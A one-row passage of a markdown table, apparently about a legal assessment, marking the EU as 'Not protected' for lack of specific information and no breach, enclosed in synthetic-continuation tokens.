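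| | EU | Not protected | Lack of specific information, and no breach |
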